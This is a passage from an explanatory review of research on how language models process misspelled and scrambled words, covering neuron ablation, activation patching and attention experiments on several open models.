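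In Gemma 2 2B, this ablation lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelled definitions, but also from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean ones. If the ablation had only damaged the model in general, making 16% of all previously correct answers wrong, accuracy on misspelled definitions would have fallen to 0.86 × 0.84 = 0.72, almost exactly the observed 0.73. The last column of the table gives this estimate for five of the models.

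| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after | Typo accuracy, before and after | Typo accuracy expected from general damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00, 0.84 | 0.92, 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.00, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.85 | 0.89 |

In six of the ten models, typo accuracy after the ablation was about as high as expected from general damage alone, or higher. It was 4 to 6 points lower than expected in three of the four Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 1B, so the ablated neurons may help with typos in those models beyond their general role. The comparison is slightly biased against finding typo-specific neurons, because the clean definitions were chosen to give perfect accuracy, so accuracy on them could only fall.

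The typo neurons clearly affect clean accuracy, since switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by at most three points in every model except Llama 3.2 1B, where it fell by nine. The researchers conclude that typo neurons also handle general features of grammar or word structure, but acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disturb. A neuron that fires at the odd fragment "neg" in "youneg" would get a high score even if it only hindered the repair.

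The same experiment with attention heads was even less conclusive. In Gemma 2 27B, removing "typo heads" lowered accuracy on clean text to 0.69, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it to 0.35. In the Llama models, removing either kind of head broke the models almost completely. One of the supposed typo heads in Gemma 2 9B turned out to mark sentence boundaries.

### Does the surrounding text help?

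The two studies seem to disagree about how much models use context. Wei and colleagues conclude that models identify scrambled words from their letters and hardly use the rest of the sentence. The typo-neuron study concludes that neurons in the middle layers use wider context to do the main part of the repair.

The second claim has weaker support. The researchers found many typo neurons in the middle layers of all ten models, where earlier work by others had located the processing of wider context. They didn't test this by removing context. In the Gemma models, they found more active typo neurons in the earlier part of the middle layers when a typo left the answer intact than when it spoiled the answer. This suggests that those layers are important but doesn't show what information they use.

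Wei and colleagues removed context, but this probably mattered little because their words were long. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* points out that short words such as "form" and "from" can become indistinguishable when a reader ignores the order of the inner letters. A word of ten or more letters is unlikely to be confused with another in this way. In the formula for an ideal predictor, the channel factor already identifies the long word, so the prior adds little. The result might be different for a short scrambled word such as "morf", which could be either "form" or "from".

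It also matters where in the sentence they measured the hidden state. A model that reads from left to right can't use later words to change the hidden state at an earlier one. If a sentence begins with the scrambled word, removing all the context after it would therefore leave the score unchanged. The definition task is different because the model answers after reading everything. Even if its state at "youneg" remains unclear, it can combine that state with the one at "swan" when it produces "cygnet".

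Kaplan and colleagues' results support this way of reconciling the two studies, because removing the preceding text hardly reduced the number of words they recovered. Before the model reaches the next word, it seems to rely mostly on the letters to identify the current one. The rest of the sentence probably contributes more at later positions, where the model puts the answer together. One could test this by scrambling short, ambiguous words and separately varying the text before and after them.

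### Repairing the hidden states

Activation patching shows more directly where damaged words affect the answer. Garg and Beck ran models on prompts garbled by replacing words or shuffling letters, replaced the hidden states at some positions with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In the pretrained models, patching the garbled words had a larger effect than patching the intact words in early layers, but a smaller effect in later layers. The layer where this reversed depended on the task.

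Their ten-layer model for number sequences showed the pattern most clearly. At the first layer, patching a damaged position had about twenty times the effect of patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching damaged positions had almost no effect. In the last layers, nearly all the effect came from patching the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

The patching results are better evidence of when information moves on from the damaged words than of what form it has by then. Patching in a clean copy would have little effect after the early layers if those layers had repaired the damaged words, but also if the later positions had already received the relevant information and the model no longer used the damaged ones. In the second case, the damaged state could still be quite unlike the clean one. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so a large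 effect doesn't necessarily mean that the patch helped.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, separately changed the tokens a model receives and the attention it gives them. They first measured the harm from typos in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of reasoning questions. In a tenth of the words, they either replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and to 56.9% with swapped ones. Adding fillers such as "um" barely changed it.

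Wrong keys also lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 across the four sets, from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. The model was tested on only 100 questions per set, so the larger drop with reasoning may be partly chance.

Zhu and colleagues use the term "attention diversion" for their finding that fragments of misspelled words often receive more attention than their share of the text. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the damaged words received about 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. A model needs attention between the pieces of a split word to assemble it, so this attention is not necessarily wasted, although "diversion" suggests it is. When the researchers weakened attention to tokens with unusual hidden states, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. They take this as evidence that the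 model needs the fragments. But some of those tokens may not have been typos, so some of the harm could have another cause.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran a model on maths problems containing typos, substituting the attention pattern from the clean version of each problem, then the clean token embeddings, then both. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to typos each change restored. A negative number means that accuracy fell further, and "unclear" means that the result could be chance.

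| Model | Points lost to typos | Clean attention only | Clean tokens only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% (unclear) | +25% (unclear) | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% (unclear) | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% (unclear) | −50% (unclear) |

The percentages for Qwen look extreme partly because typos lowered its score by only 14 points. With 100 problems per condition, all the estimates are rough. Still, clean attention clearly hurt performance in three of the four models. If a model quickly turned each misspelled word into the state it uses for the correct one, attention that works for the clean text should have worked for the damaged text too.

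That is some evidence against an early and complete repair, but it doesn't exclude a later one. In the clean run, "doctor" occupies one position, so the clean pattern probably lacks the links needed to join do/ct/ro, and imposing it may have kept the model from joining them. If so, the result fits the findings on split words, where attention between the pieces comes first.

The maths problems are also poorly suited to studying misspelled words, because the typos could hit numbers. A swap can turn "48" into "84", which changes the right answer. Of the problems the models had solved without typos, they got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% wrong when it didn't. Restoring the clean tokens also restored digits that no reader could have worked out from the damaged text. The Tokyo team avoided this by leaving numerals unchanged in its scrambling experiments.

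Zhu and colleagues also compared swapped letters with the kind of errors that scanning software makes. Scanning errors broke words into even more pieces than swaps did, yet Llama-3.3-70B solved 91% of the maths problems containing them, compared with 79% of those with swaps and 95% of the clean ones. The researchers think the pieces left by scanning errors are more familiar to the model. Numbers may also be easier to guess after a scanning error, such as "O" for "0", than after swapping digits, which produces a different valid number. Either way, breaking words into more pieces doesn't by itself stop a model from recovering the text.

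None of these experiments used zalgo text, and there seems to be no published causal work on it. Zhuo and colleagues' work on invisible characters comes closest, but they didn't alter the hidden states. Nobody appears to have published the patching test with "Fncare" and Germany described earlier. It would need only an open model and a list of garbled names, and repeating it with zalgo marks on the same names would extend it to the case that started the argument.
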